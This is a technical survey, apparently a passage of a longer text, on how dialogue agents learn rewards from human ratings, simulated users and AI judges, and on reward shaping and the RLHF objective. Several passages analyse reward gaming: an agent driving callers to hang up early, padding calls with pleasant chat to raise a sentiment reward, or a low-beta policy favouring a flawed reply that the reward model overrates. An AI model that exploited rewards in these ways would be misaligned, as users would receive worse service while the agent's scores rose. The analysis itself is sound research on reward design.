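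Ultes and colleagues also tested whether experts' ratings can stand in for users' ratings, by training five kinds of classifier on the experts' ratings and using them to predict the users'. Average recall across the five rating levels was about 0.34, compared with 0.2 for guessing and 0.36 to 0.50 for classifiers trained on the users' own ratings. The two groups of classifiers did about equally well in rank correlation. Expert labels can therefore teach a model which turns users like better, but they are worse at teaching it the exact rating, which a reward such as 5(iq − 1) − T uses.

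Ultes and colleagues recommend expert ratings anyway, because they are cheaper and models predict them more accurately. The second reason is weak, because ratings made by subtracting a point for every speech recognition failure would be even easier to predict. In fact, Schmitt and colleagues found that counts of such failures were among the most informative features, and assume that recognition performance influenced the raters.

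### Rating one response at a time

The interaction-quality rules suit a call with one purpose, but someone talking to Amazon's assistant Alexa may switch from music to the calendar to the weather. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scheme called Response Quality, in which annotators rate each response separately. A 1 means the system failed to understand the user's goal, a 3 means it partly satisfied the goal, and a 5 means it satisfied the goal completely. Annotators hear the audio, have access to the whole conversation, and consider what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request.

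Bodigutla and colleagues compared the two schemes by giving eight users 30 goals. Users rated each response for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Annotators then rated the same turns.

| | Response Quality | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with users' ratings | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The advantage is large, but the test was narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract links the 0.94 correlation to conversations from 26 domains, but the description of the user study mentions only eight, and in six of those each request takes a single turn. The 26 domains supplied the 30,500 turns used to train the satisfaction model, and 90% of those turns also came from single-turn domains. Annotators could also have reached a correlation of 0.94 while using the scale differently.

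Annotators agreed much less on interaction quality here than on the bus calls because they disagreed about where a new request began. The rules require them to judge unrelated requests independently, so they first have to decide where each one starts. A follow-up paper, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), reports a kappa of only 0.16 for that decision. Its figures for interaction quality, 0.20 and 0.32, are slightly lower than the original paper's.

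Response Quality makes it easier to find the turn that went wrong. Experts can also label the whole dialogue, which avoids combining ratings of single turns. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* describes a procedure in which experts rate the dialogue's overall quality and separately label attributes such as whether the user reached their goal and how the user felt. The attributes did not fully account for the overall rating, so a checklist of attributes would have missed part of what the experts were judging.

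### Crowdworkers reading transcripts

Crowdworkers can label thousands of dialogues quickly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing*, put 11,000 bus dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid five cents for each. About 700 workers rated them in 45 days. The workers answered five questions, including whether they understood what the user wanted, whether the system provided it and whether it was a good system overall.

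Some people click at random at that price, so Yang and colleagues rejected ratings completed in under 15 seconds, and the work of anyone who gave identical answers to a large number of dialogues. They also checked whether the answers to two questions about task success were consistent with each other and with an automatic classification based on phrases in the log. They approved 8,394 ratings. These agreed reasonably well with the automatic classification, but this is weak evidence of quality because agreement was one of the conditions for approval.

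In a separate, more informative test without these filters, three groups of 16 workers each rated 30 dialogues. Weighted kappa was above 0.6 for the category of task success, above 0.4 for whether the system had provided what the user wanted, and below 0.3 for the overall impression. The results were similar in all three groups, so agreement seems to depend more on the question than on which workers answer it.

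The workers read transcripts produced by the speech recogniser, so they had less information than someone listening to the call. If the recogniser misheard a destination and the system looked up the wrong bus, the written dialogue could still look like a success.

Crowdworkers' ratings also differ from those of the people who took part in the dialogues. In *Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants from Artificial Data*, Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had 18 people give commands to a smart-home assistant secretly operated by a person, who sometimes made mistakes on purpose. Then 101 crowdworkers read the dialogues and answered the same survey as the participants. Across 186 dialogues, the correlation between participants' and crowdworkers' ratings was 0.43 for overall quality and 0.20 for naturalness.

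Some of the difference between participants' and crowdworkers' ratings was systematic. Misunderstandings correlated more negatively with participants' ratings of the assistant's intelligence (−0.65) than with crowdworkers' (−0.50). Crowdworkers may have been more forgiving because the mistakes didn't affect them. A chatty style, such as "it's my pleasure to help", correlated with higher ratings of overall quality from crowdworkers (0.23), but had no significant correlation with participants' ratings. A reward model fitted to crowdworkers' labels would therefore put more weight on chattiness and less on getting the command right than one fitted to participants' labels.

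### Do annotators agree more on recent data?

Some recent figures are much higher than those from the bus calls, but the tasks are different.

| Label | Labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction quality, each turn (2011) | Three students | 0.31 |
| Overall impression of the system (2010) | Crowdworkers | below 0.3 (weighted) |
| Category of task success (2010) | Crowdworkers | above 0.6 (weighted) |
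| Satisfaction with a system's reply (2024) | Two experts | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Whether a phone assistant should consult the user (2025) | Two annotators | 0.64 |

The satisfaction labels come from *CAUSE*, which used GPT-4 to write replies that would turn a satisfied user into a dissatisfied one, or the reverse. Such replies are probably easier to judge than ordinary ones, so the high kappa is weak evidence of how well people would agree on everyday conversations.

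The phone figure comes from *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), which is about assistants that operate a phone's apps for the user. Two annotators decided at each step of 200 tasks whether the assistant should stop and ask something. Whenever both thought it should, they wrote questions with the same meaning, so deciding whether to ask depended more on personal judgement than deciding what to ask. The 0.64 is about the same as crowdworkers' agreement on task success fifteen years earlier, so annotators still disagree on subjective questions even though assistants have improved.

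### What averaging can and cannot fix

Su and colleagues mention collecting several ratings of the same dialogue as an effective remedy for annotators' errors. How well this works depends on the kind of error. Suppose each label is the sum of three parts:

label = true quality + b + e

Here b is a bias that all the labellers share, and e is an individual error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the individual errors are independent, averaging k labels divides their variance by k but leaves b as it was:

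expected squared error = b² + σ² / k

With individual errors of one rating point (σ = 1) and a shared bias of half a point (b = 0.5), the typical error falls as follows:

| Labels per dialogue | Error from noise alone | Error with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Three labels remove much of the error. Most of the remaining error is bias, so even a hundred labels would not bring the total below half a point.

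Majority voting can make a shared bias worse because it favors whichever answer is already more common. If several people judged each call independently, with the same error rates as the users in 2011, a majority of three would correctly report success for 99% of completed tasks, up from 94% with one person. For incomplete tasks, the majority would wrongly report success 60% of the time with three people and 67% with nine, up from 57% with one.

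To reduce a bias that annotators share, developers have to change the question they ask, the information they provide or the people who label. For instance, they could show annotators the system's database as well as the transcript, or have some participants rate the dialogues to check the crowdworkers' preference for a chatty style.

### When people want different things

The formula assumes that each dialogue has one true quality. If half of callers like an assistant that confirms every detail and rate it 5, while the other half find it tedious and rate it 1, the average is 3. That average matches neither group's opinion, and collecting more labels only makes it more precise. Yang and colleagues suspected a similar cause for the low agreement on overall impressions, since some workers may care most about whether the task got done and others about speed or how intelligent the system seems.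 They doubted that an average across different users means much and suggested evaluating each aspect separately.

A low kappa alone doesn't distinguish careless annotators from annotators with different preferences. Asking the same people again later would help, because careless answers are more likely to change than firm preferences. Removing disputed items, as Wang and colleagues did with some of the HelpSteer2 pairs, gives cleaner training data if the annotators were careless, but if they have different preferences, it removes the examples that show where they differ.

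Detailed instructions can also produce agreement without bringing the labels closer to what users want. When the bus system told a caller that it had no information on a route, some of Yang and colleagues' workers called this a success, because the system had understood the request and the gap was in the database. Others called it a failure, because the caller still didn't know when the bus left. Under Schmitt and colleagues' rule 13, raters may count such a task as completed and need not lower their rating. This makes the ratings more consistent, but a call can keep a good rating even when the caller doesn't get the information they wanted.

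## Can simulated users or AI judges supply the labels?

Human labels are slow to collect, and for real users nobody can check them against the user's goal. A user simulator solves both problems for simple tasks, because a program chooses the user's goal and can check whether the dialogue achieved it. An AI judge, a language model that labels replies or dialogues in place of a person, makes labelling faster, but nobody can check its labels against a real user's goal either.

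### A caller made from a goal and a stack

The simulated calls that Su and colleagues used for their success classifier came from an agenda-based simulator. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes how such a simulator works. The simulator produces codes for what the user means, such as inform(drinks = beer) or request(phone), rather than speech or text. A simulated call has four steps.

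1. **Draw a goal.** The program randomly picks constraints (a bar that serves beer in the town centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number).
2. **Fill the agenda.** The agenda is a stack of things to say. Each constraint becomes a statement, each request becomes a question, and "goodbye" goes at the bottom.
3. **Talk.** At each turn, the simulated user takes one or more items off the top. The system's answer then puts new items on top or removes questions that it has answered.
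4. **Check the result.** After the call, the program compares what the system provided with the goal.

In the paper's example, the stack changes as follows:

| What the system does | Change to the stack | What the user takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the caller | Starts with all seven items | Bar, beer |
| Offers a wine bar and asks about price | Adds a correction and "cheap" | The correction |
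| Checks that beer is right | Adds "yes" | Yes, cheap, central |
| Recommends Murphy's on Main Square | Loses the questions about name and address | Question about the phone number |
| Gives the number | Only "goodbye" is left | Goodbye |

The price was not part of the original goal. The simulator added it when the system asked, and it can also drop a constraint if the database has no match. The program records these changes, so it always has a current record of the goal.

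Real systems make errors in interpreting what people say, so developers add an error model between the simulated user and the system. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) uses two kinds of error. One changes the type of dialogue act, such as a statement to a question, and the other changes the details, such as "English" to "Indian". Su and colleagues set the error rate to 15% for their classifier's training data.

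In the call about Murphy's, the system provided everything in five turns, so the return is 20 − 5 = 15, and no one had to judge the call. The simulated user also can't forget a question, unlike the caller who forgot to ask for Cote's address, because each question stays on the stack until the user asks it or the system answers it unprompted.

### What developers have to build first

Once a user simulator is built, each extra label takes only computing time. Schatzmann and colleagues trained a policy on 60,000 simulated dialogues, compared with the 11,000 that Yang and colleagues put on Mechanical Turk. But somebody first has to define the codes, connect the simulator to a database and write rules for how users respond. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes this work as labour-intensive and error-prone even for a simple restaurant search, which has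 many special cases.

Developers can train a simulated user on recorded calls instead of writing all the rules, but this also requires annotation. In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) explain that earlier methods needed labels for the dialogue state at every turn, which are expensive and hard for annotators to agree on. Their method treats the agenda as hidden and estimates it from the codes for what each side said. This removes most of the annotation, but developers still need real calls and a way to convert them into codes.

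Schatzmann and colleagues set the first simulator's probabilities by hand, without using recorded data. The policy trained on it still recommended a suitable place in 145 of 160 calls with real people (91%), although the speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. This is good evidence that a crude simulator can train a usable agent, but a reward model has a harder task because it must recognise failure in calls with real people.

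### Callers who never hang up

In 2018, Su and colleagues compared simulated calls with calls from paid users by compressing each call into 64 numbers and plotting the results on a two-dimensional map. Successful calls looked similar in both sets. They were mostly short, and the user and the system exchanged information clearly.

In failed calls, simulated users usually stayed until the 30-turn limit, because their patience setting ended a call only after the system had repeated itself a certain number of times. Real users also left for many other reasons, such as inconsistent answers.

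A reward model fitted to the simulated calls can therefore learn that calls that end early are successful. Suppose a real caller gets two contradictory answers and hangs up in the fourth turn. The correct return is −4, but a model that misclassifies the call as a success gives 20 − 4 = 16. This is more than the 14 points for finding someone a restaurant in six turns, so the agent would earn more by making callers hang up.

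Su and colleagues' results suggest that the problem was mild in practice. They trained agents with three kinds of reward and measured how often callers reported success between the 400th and 500th training calls. The rate was 89.0% (± 1.8) with a classifier fitted to 1,000 simulated dialogues, 90.7% (± 1.7) with callers' own answers as the reward, and 91.7% (± 1.6) with a reward model that learned from callers during training. These differences are not statistically significant. The classifier's input also includes the system's actions and its confidence about what the caller wanted, so the classifier need not rely on length alone. However, all the callers were paid to complete a set task, which probably made them more patient than people looking for somewhere to eat.

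### Language models that play the user

A language model can play the user without hand-written rules. The usual method is to give the model a goal and tell it to act like a human user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared this method with three others:

- **Real opening:** a person's actual first message starts the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
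- **Personas:** the prompt also describes a type of user, such as an impatient one who expects fast answers.
- **Fine-tuning:** developers train the model further on what real users wrote, so that it learns to produce the user's side of a conversation. Suh and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models.

Some developers have also started using the stack again. In *ARGUS* (2026), a language model first updates an agenda and is not allowed to write any dialogue. A second step then turns the updated agenda into a message.

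*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested how closely such simulators match people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same customer-service agent. The researchers combined six measures, including communication style, reactions to errors and ratings of the agent, into an index from 0 to 100. Comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models were not reliably closer to people. The differences were large for GPT-4o, an older model:

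| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Trying a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might only mention a return and a first name. This makes the job easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A reward model fitted to the simulated conversations would have few examples of failures caused by vague or impatient customers, which are the cases where an agent most needs to improve.

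The gap could be even larger with real customers, since the participants, like the simulators, were acting out assigned tasks. Changing the prompt does not easily close the gap. When the researchers used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviours became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. It suggests combining pairs of simulators that each capture behaviours the other misses.

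### Is the success label still exact?

In τ-bench, a program labels each conversation by checking the final database against the correct result, so no one has to annotate it. But these labels often differed from the judgments of the people who had played the customer. Those people judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

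The check may miss much of what users care about, as the researchers conclude. It accepts only one final state, so it can reject a solution that would have satisfied the customer. But customers can't see the database, and some may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong order. Users of the Cambridge information line in 2011 made this kind of mistake in 57% of incomplete calls. We can't tell from the percentages alone how many of the disagreements were the customers' mistakes and how many were the check's.

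Simulated users can also fill in the satisfaction survey, but their answers are biased. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It judged task success slightly more strictly than people did. Collecting more simulated answers would not remove this bias.

### Does a more realistic user train a better assistant?

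Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small language model (3 billion weights) with different simulated users. They kept everything else the same, including the reward, which came from two AI judges. They compared the trained assistants with the original model on WildBench, a set of tasks taken from real conversations, where three other AI judges applied a checklist to each reply.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original assistant |
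|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% |

Using a larger model for the fine-tuned user raised the win rate to 75.0%. Using larger and newer models for the role-playing user made no significant difference, perhaps because they write more fluently but don't behave more like people.

The researchers also had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. So a simulator based on real conversations helped, at least for writing tasks with a small assistant.

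This seems to conflict with the customer-service study, where models fine-tuned to imitate users scored below most of the prompted models. UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed for their own simulator, scored only 62.0. The difference is likely due to the task. τ-bench customers have to follow detailed instructions, which small fine-tuned models do badly, while Suh and colleagues used their simulator for the kind of open conversation it was trained on. A team that wants realistic simulated customers probably needs recordings of real customers in its own domain.

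### How AI judges work

Suh and colleagues needed AI judges to supply the reward because a request for a better blog post can't be checked against a database entry. Two judges each read the whole conversation and a scoring guide, then give a score from 0 to 10, and the reward is the average. The judges also see a summary of what the user wants, which the assistant doesn't see. This brings back some of the advantage of the old simulator, but the reward now depends on a language model's opinion instead of an exact check.

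*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to train an agent that offers emotional support. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 under three differently worded prompts, partly by comparing it with a reference answer. The program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 become 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.83. It then multiplies the score for the final reply by other scores, such as one for the choice of support strategy, so that an agent can't make up for an unhelpful reply by describing the user's feelings correctly. People preferred the trained agent to an earlier system in 75% of comparisons.

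Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of wording but can't remove a preference the judge shows under every wording. In *ToolTurns* (2026), for example, an AI judge rated simulated users' messages at 0.851 on average and those in a human reference set at 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes the difference mainly to longer conversations and a wordier, more cooperative style. The scores were nearly equal on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length. An AI judge may therefore give high marks to the same habits that make simulated users unrealistic.

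The experiment by Suh and colleagues also gives reason for caution. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulated user, AI judges gave the original assistant 60.9 out of 100 and the one trained with the role-playing user 72.9, but people had no preference between the two. The researchers blame the unrealistic simulator, but these scores come from conversations with the more realistic one, so the judges may be partly responsible. However, the two tests covered different tasks, and the one with people included only writing tasks.

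### The same budget for people and machines

AI labels cost so much less than human labels that comparing equal numbers of each can be misleading, so Banerjee and colleagues compared equal budgets. They made synthetic data with two language models. The first, with 8 billion weights, played both the user and the assistant in conversations of one to three turns and wrote two versions of the last reply. The second, with 32 billion, compared the two versions 32 times in random order, and the majority of its choices decided which was better. They also made synthetic data for a second task, summarising Reddit posts.

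A synthetic example cost about 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. For human examples, they assumed $1.30 each. The same money therefore buys very different amounts of helpfulness data:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on each kind of data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) after the usual imitation step. Another AI judge compared the trained models' replies to 2,048 test prompts with reference replies.

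Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo, it fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level, where 17.5% of replies stopped mid-sentence, up from 5.5%. All the examples came from the same small model and the same judge, so additional ones probably added little new information.

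Human data followed the opposite pattern. With up to $1,000 worth of comparisons from HelpSteer3, the models' performance barely changed. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

Human data never matched synthetic data for training models to summarise. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with $300 of human data and reached only 53% with $15,600.

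The researchers tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, but the average result never beat using the better source alone.

The choice of human data also mattered. One dataset uses votes on Reddit comments as a measure of preference, and all three models did worse after training on it than with no training. Jokes and widely seen comments also attract votes, so votes are a poor substitute for asking someone which reply is more helpful.

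### How far can we trust the comparison?

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of a human example from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on about 45,000 examples. The estimate covers only annotators' pay. HelpSteer3 had three to five people label each comparison, so its real cost may have been higher. The conclusions hold for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, and the price would have to fall to 4 cents before $400 could buy the 10,000 human examples that made the difference on helpfulness. Errors in the estimate are therefore unlikely to reverse the result for small budgets, but they affect the budget at which human data becomes competitive.

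The scoring is a bigger weakness. An AI judge chose the synthetic labels and another one measured the results, so a taste shared by both would favour synthetic data. To check the second judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Agreement | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 80% | 60% |
| Between the judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
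| Between the judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. The usual bias towards long replies probably doesn't explain the results, because models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter replies than those trained on human data.

The study also doesn't isolate the value of the labels. The models learned from the text of the preferred replies as well as from the choice between replies, and an already trained assistant had written the synthetic replies. Much of the early improvement could come from imitating that assistant, which would have helped even if the judge had chosen at random. The study does show that synthetic data is a cheap way to turn a small base model into a reasonable assistant. But because the researchers used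 DPO, they never fitted a separate reward model, so they didn't test whether one fitted to AI labels would score an agent's new replies as well as one fitted to human labels.

The generator and the trained models were also small. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, but it would cost more per example.

### When the judge has to score every reply

Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 cost of the synthetic helpfulness data, mainly because each pair received 32 votes. That is still cheap because the judge labels each pair only once, whereas a judge used directly as the reward has to score every reply the agent writes during training.

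Using an AI judge as the reward can be expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 12 billion weights to correct false statements in its own long answers. Checking a correction may require a web search, so their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with search access. They estimated that using it as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, or more than $1,100 per step.

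They used the judge to label a set of examples instead, and fitted small models called probes to predict its labels. A probe reads the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text, much as a reward model's last layer does. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the same 300 steps, roughly 90 times less. (This presumably leaves out the cost of the judge's original labels.)

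The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors initially, and the rest came from finding and correcting errors while it was answering. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistakes in its labels could have affected both the training and the result, although the researchers checked its labels by hand.

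Most dialogue rewards don't require a web search for every claim, so judging an ordinary customer-service call should cost much less. But the same method works for any expensive judge, human or machine. Developers can buy a limited number of labels, then fit a cheap model to them that can score everything else.

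## How does the learned reward train the agent, and what goes wrong?

Many dialogue rewards, such as the one for Walker's email agent, come only at the end of a call. The learning algorithm then has to determine which of the agent's actions led to the reward.

A simple learning algorithm makes every action in a high-scoring call a little more likely and every action in a low-scoring call a little less likely. A pointless question in a successful call therefore gets as much credit as the right recommendation. These errors average out because the pointless question also turns up in failed calls, but this can take many calls. Suppose that confirming the type of food raises the chance of success from 70% to 75%. If success earns 20 points, confirming adds an average of one point per call, while the scores of individual calls have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The agent would need roughly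 640 calls with the confirmation and 640 without it before the difference was twice its standard error.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Developers can speed up learning by also rewarding progress during the call, which is known as reward shaping. This is risky, because an agent that earns points for every detail it collects might keep asking for details instead of finding a restaurant. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a safe form of shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Developers choose a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how well the call is going. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and earns the reward r, it receives

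r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points when the potential rises and loses them when it falls.

Suppose γ = 1 and the agent finds a restaurant in three turns. The hand-written rewards are −1, −1 and 19, because each turn loses one point and success on the last turn adds 20. The potential is 5 at the start, 9 once the agent has the price range, 14 once it also has the type of food, and 0 when the call ends.

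| Turn | Original reward | Potential before | Potential after | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 14 | 0 | −14 | 5 |
| Return | 17 | | | −5 | 12 |

The added terms are (9 − 5) + (14 − 9) + (0 − 14). The 9s and 14s cancel, leaving 0 − 5, so every call that starts in this state loses exactly 5 points. If the caller hangs up after three turns, the return is −8 instead of −3, so success is still worth 20 points more than failure. The best policy therefore stays the same, but the agent gets its first positive reward after one good question instead of at the end of the call.

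For any discount factor γ, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the return with shaping as the return without it plus γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), where N is the number of steps. Single steps in a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the agent can't raise its return by repeating the loop.

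The potential must be zero at the end of every dialogue. Each step normally subtracts the potential the agent gained in the previous step, but no step follows the last one, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the agent could keep the 14 points when a caller hung up after two turns, it would have more incentive to drive callers away at that stage. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless developers know more about the task.

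Even safe shaping can slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as setting the agent's initial estimate of each state's value to the potential, and a bad estimate takes time to correct. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes an agent that must walk to a goal and avoid lava. The potential is negative and rises towards zero as the agent gets closer to the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode and sets the potential to zero, which adds 0.5 to the reward if the agent is halfway to the goal, while the best step towards the goal adds at most 0.12. The best policy still avoids the lava, but an untrained agent gets an immediate bonus for stepping into it. A dialogue agent with negative potentials would get a similar bonus whenever a caller hung up.

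### Potentials learned from scored dialogues

Scored dialogues can show how well a call is going at each stage. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, tried this with 600 simulated calls to a restaurant system that chose its actions at random. The state records how many of three search criteria (location, price and type of food) are empty, filled or confirmed. A formula scored each call:

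score = −3 × empty + 0.25 × right − 0.75 × wrong − 0.015 × turns

The value of a state is roughly the average score of the calls that passed through it. The reward for each step is the change in this value, with an offset at the start of the call.

These rewards replace the original score instead of adding to it, so the result of Ng and colleagues does not fully apply. Apart from discounting, a call's return is the average score of all calls that ended in the same state. Two calls that end with three confirmed criteria therefore get the same return, even if one has the wrong price range.

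El Asri and colleagues compared this method with two others: giving the exact score at the end, and their earlier method of choosing step rewards that add up to the score. They tested each policy on 200 simulated calls.

| Reward during training | Average score (95% interval) | Turns | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in state value | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Step rewards fitted to the score | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 7.7 | 0 |
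| Exact score at the end | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 8.6 | 0.8 |

The first policy made longer calls because it confirmed all three criteria. No policy left a criterion empty, so the scores imply about 0.45 wrong criteria per call for the first policy and 0.6 for the third. However, the intervals overlap, and a program rather than people supplied both the callers and the scores. With 2,300 training calls, the difference between the first and third policies shrank from 0.12 to 0.09.

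Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, used a neural network to learn the potential. They object to spreading ratings over the steps of a dialogue and using the result as the reward itself, because this changes the best policy. Their network outputs a number pₜ at each turn, and training makes these numbers add up to the return R:

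loss = (R − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N))²

This requires only one label per dialogue. Su and colleagues then used the network's output at each turn as the potential and added the shaping term to the usual reward. The outputs are shares of the return rather than estimates of how well the call has gone so far, so they are an odd choice of potential. But a poor potential affects only the speed of learning, as long as it is set to zero at the end of the dialogue.

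The network learned from 18,000 simulated calls. In a test with a simulated user, agents with this shaping learned faster over their first 1,000 calls than agents without it. They also learned faster than agents with a hand-written potential, which required knowing the user's task. Su and colleagues then trained agents with paid users for 400 calls, averaging results over three policies per method, and the agents with shaping again improved faster early on. That is better evidence than simulation alone, but the benefit may be small in practice because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, developers who have a simulator could use it to train the agent before it talks to anyone.

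### Users' mood as a reward

In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) rewarded an agent based on how its users seemed to feel. They labelled the user's mood in 517 turns from 50 calls to a bus information service, marking 253 turns as negative, 254 as neutral and only 10 as positive. A classifier learned to predict these labels from the caller's voice, the caller's words and eight measures of events such as interruptions and repeated questions.

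The baseline agent received 20 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for every other turn. Shi and Yu replaced the −1 with

−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

where each P is the classifier's probability for that mood. A turn that is 60% likely to be negative and 40% likely to be neutral costs 3.4 points.

The agent trained with simulated users, which have no moods, so the program took the event measures from a real caller's turn with a similar history and ran the classifier on those. It found a match for only 36% of turns. For the other turns, the best version of the reward used fixed penalties for repeated questions. It also included an extra penalty for interruptions. With this version, the success rate eventually reached 94.3%, compared with 92.4% for the baseline (p < .01), and calls were shorter. The penalties probably helped because the agent received them as soon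 as it wasted time. Nobody rated the resulting calls, so the experiment does not show that real callers would be less annoyed.

This reward is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is best. Few bus callers sounded pleased, so the agent had little to exploit. But if an agent could make its users sound pleased half the time and neutral the other half, each turn would earn 4.5 points. Ignoring the discount factor, five extra turns of pleasant chat would then earn more than finding the bus.

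### The objective for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually receive one score for a complete reply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the dominant method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to preference comparisons and then train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

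Here x is the prompt and y is a reply. As in DPO, π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen starting model and β controls how far the policy may move from it. The first term favours replies with high scores. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's replies. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy writes more replies that the starting model would rarely write. The penalty therefore keeps the policy's replies close to the kinds that the annotators judged.

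If β is 0.1 and training has made a reply 100 times more likely, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.1 × ln(100) ≈ 0.46 points.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1 (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). The smaller β is, the more differences in reward change the probabilities.

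*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible replies:

| Reply | True quality | Learned reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% |

The bad reply has the highest reward because of a feature that has nothing to do with quality. It is so rare that the reward model would look accurate in a test on typical replies. With the formula above, different values of β give these policies:

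| β | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
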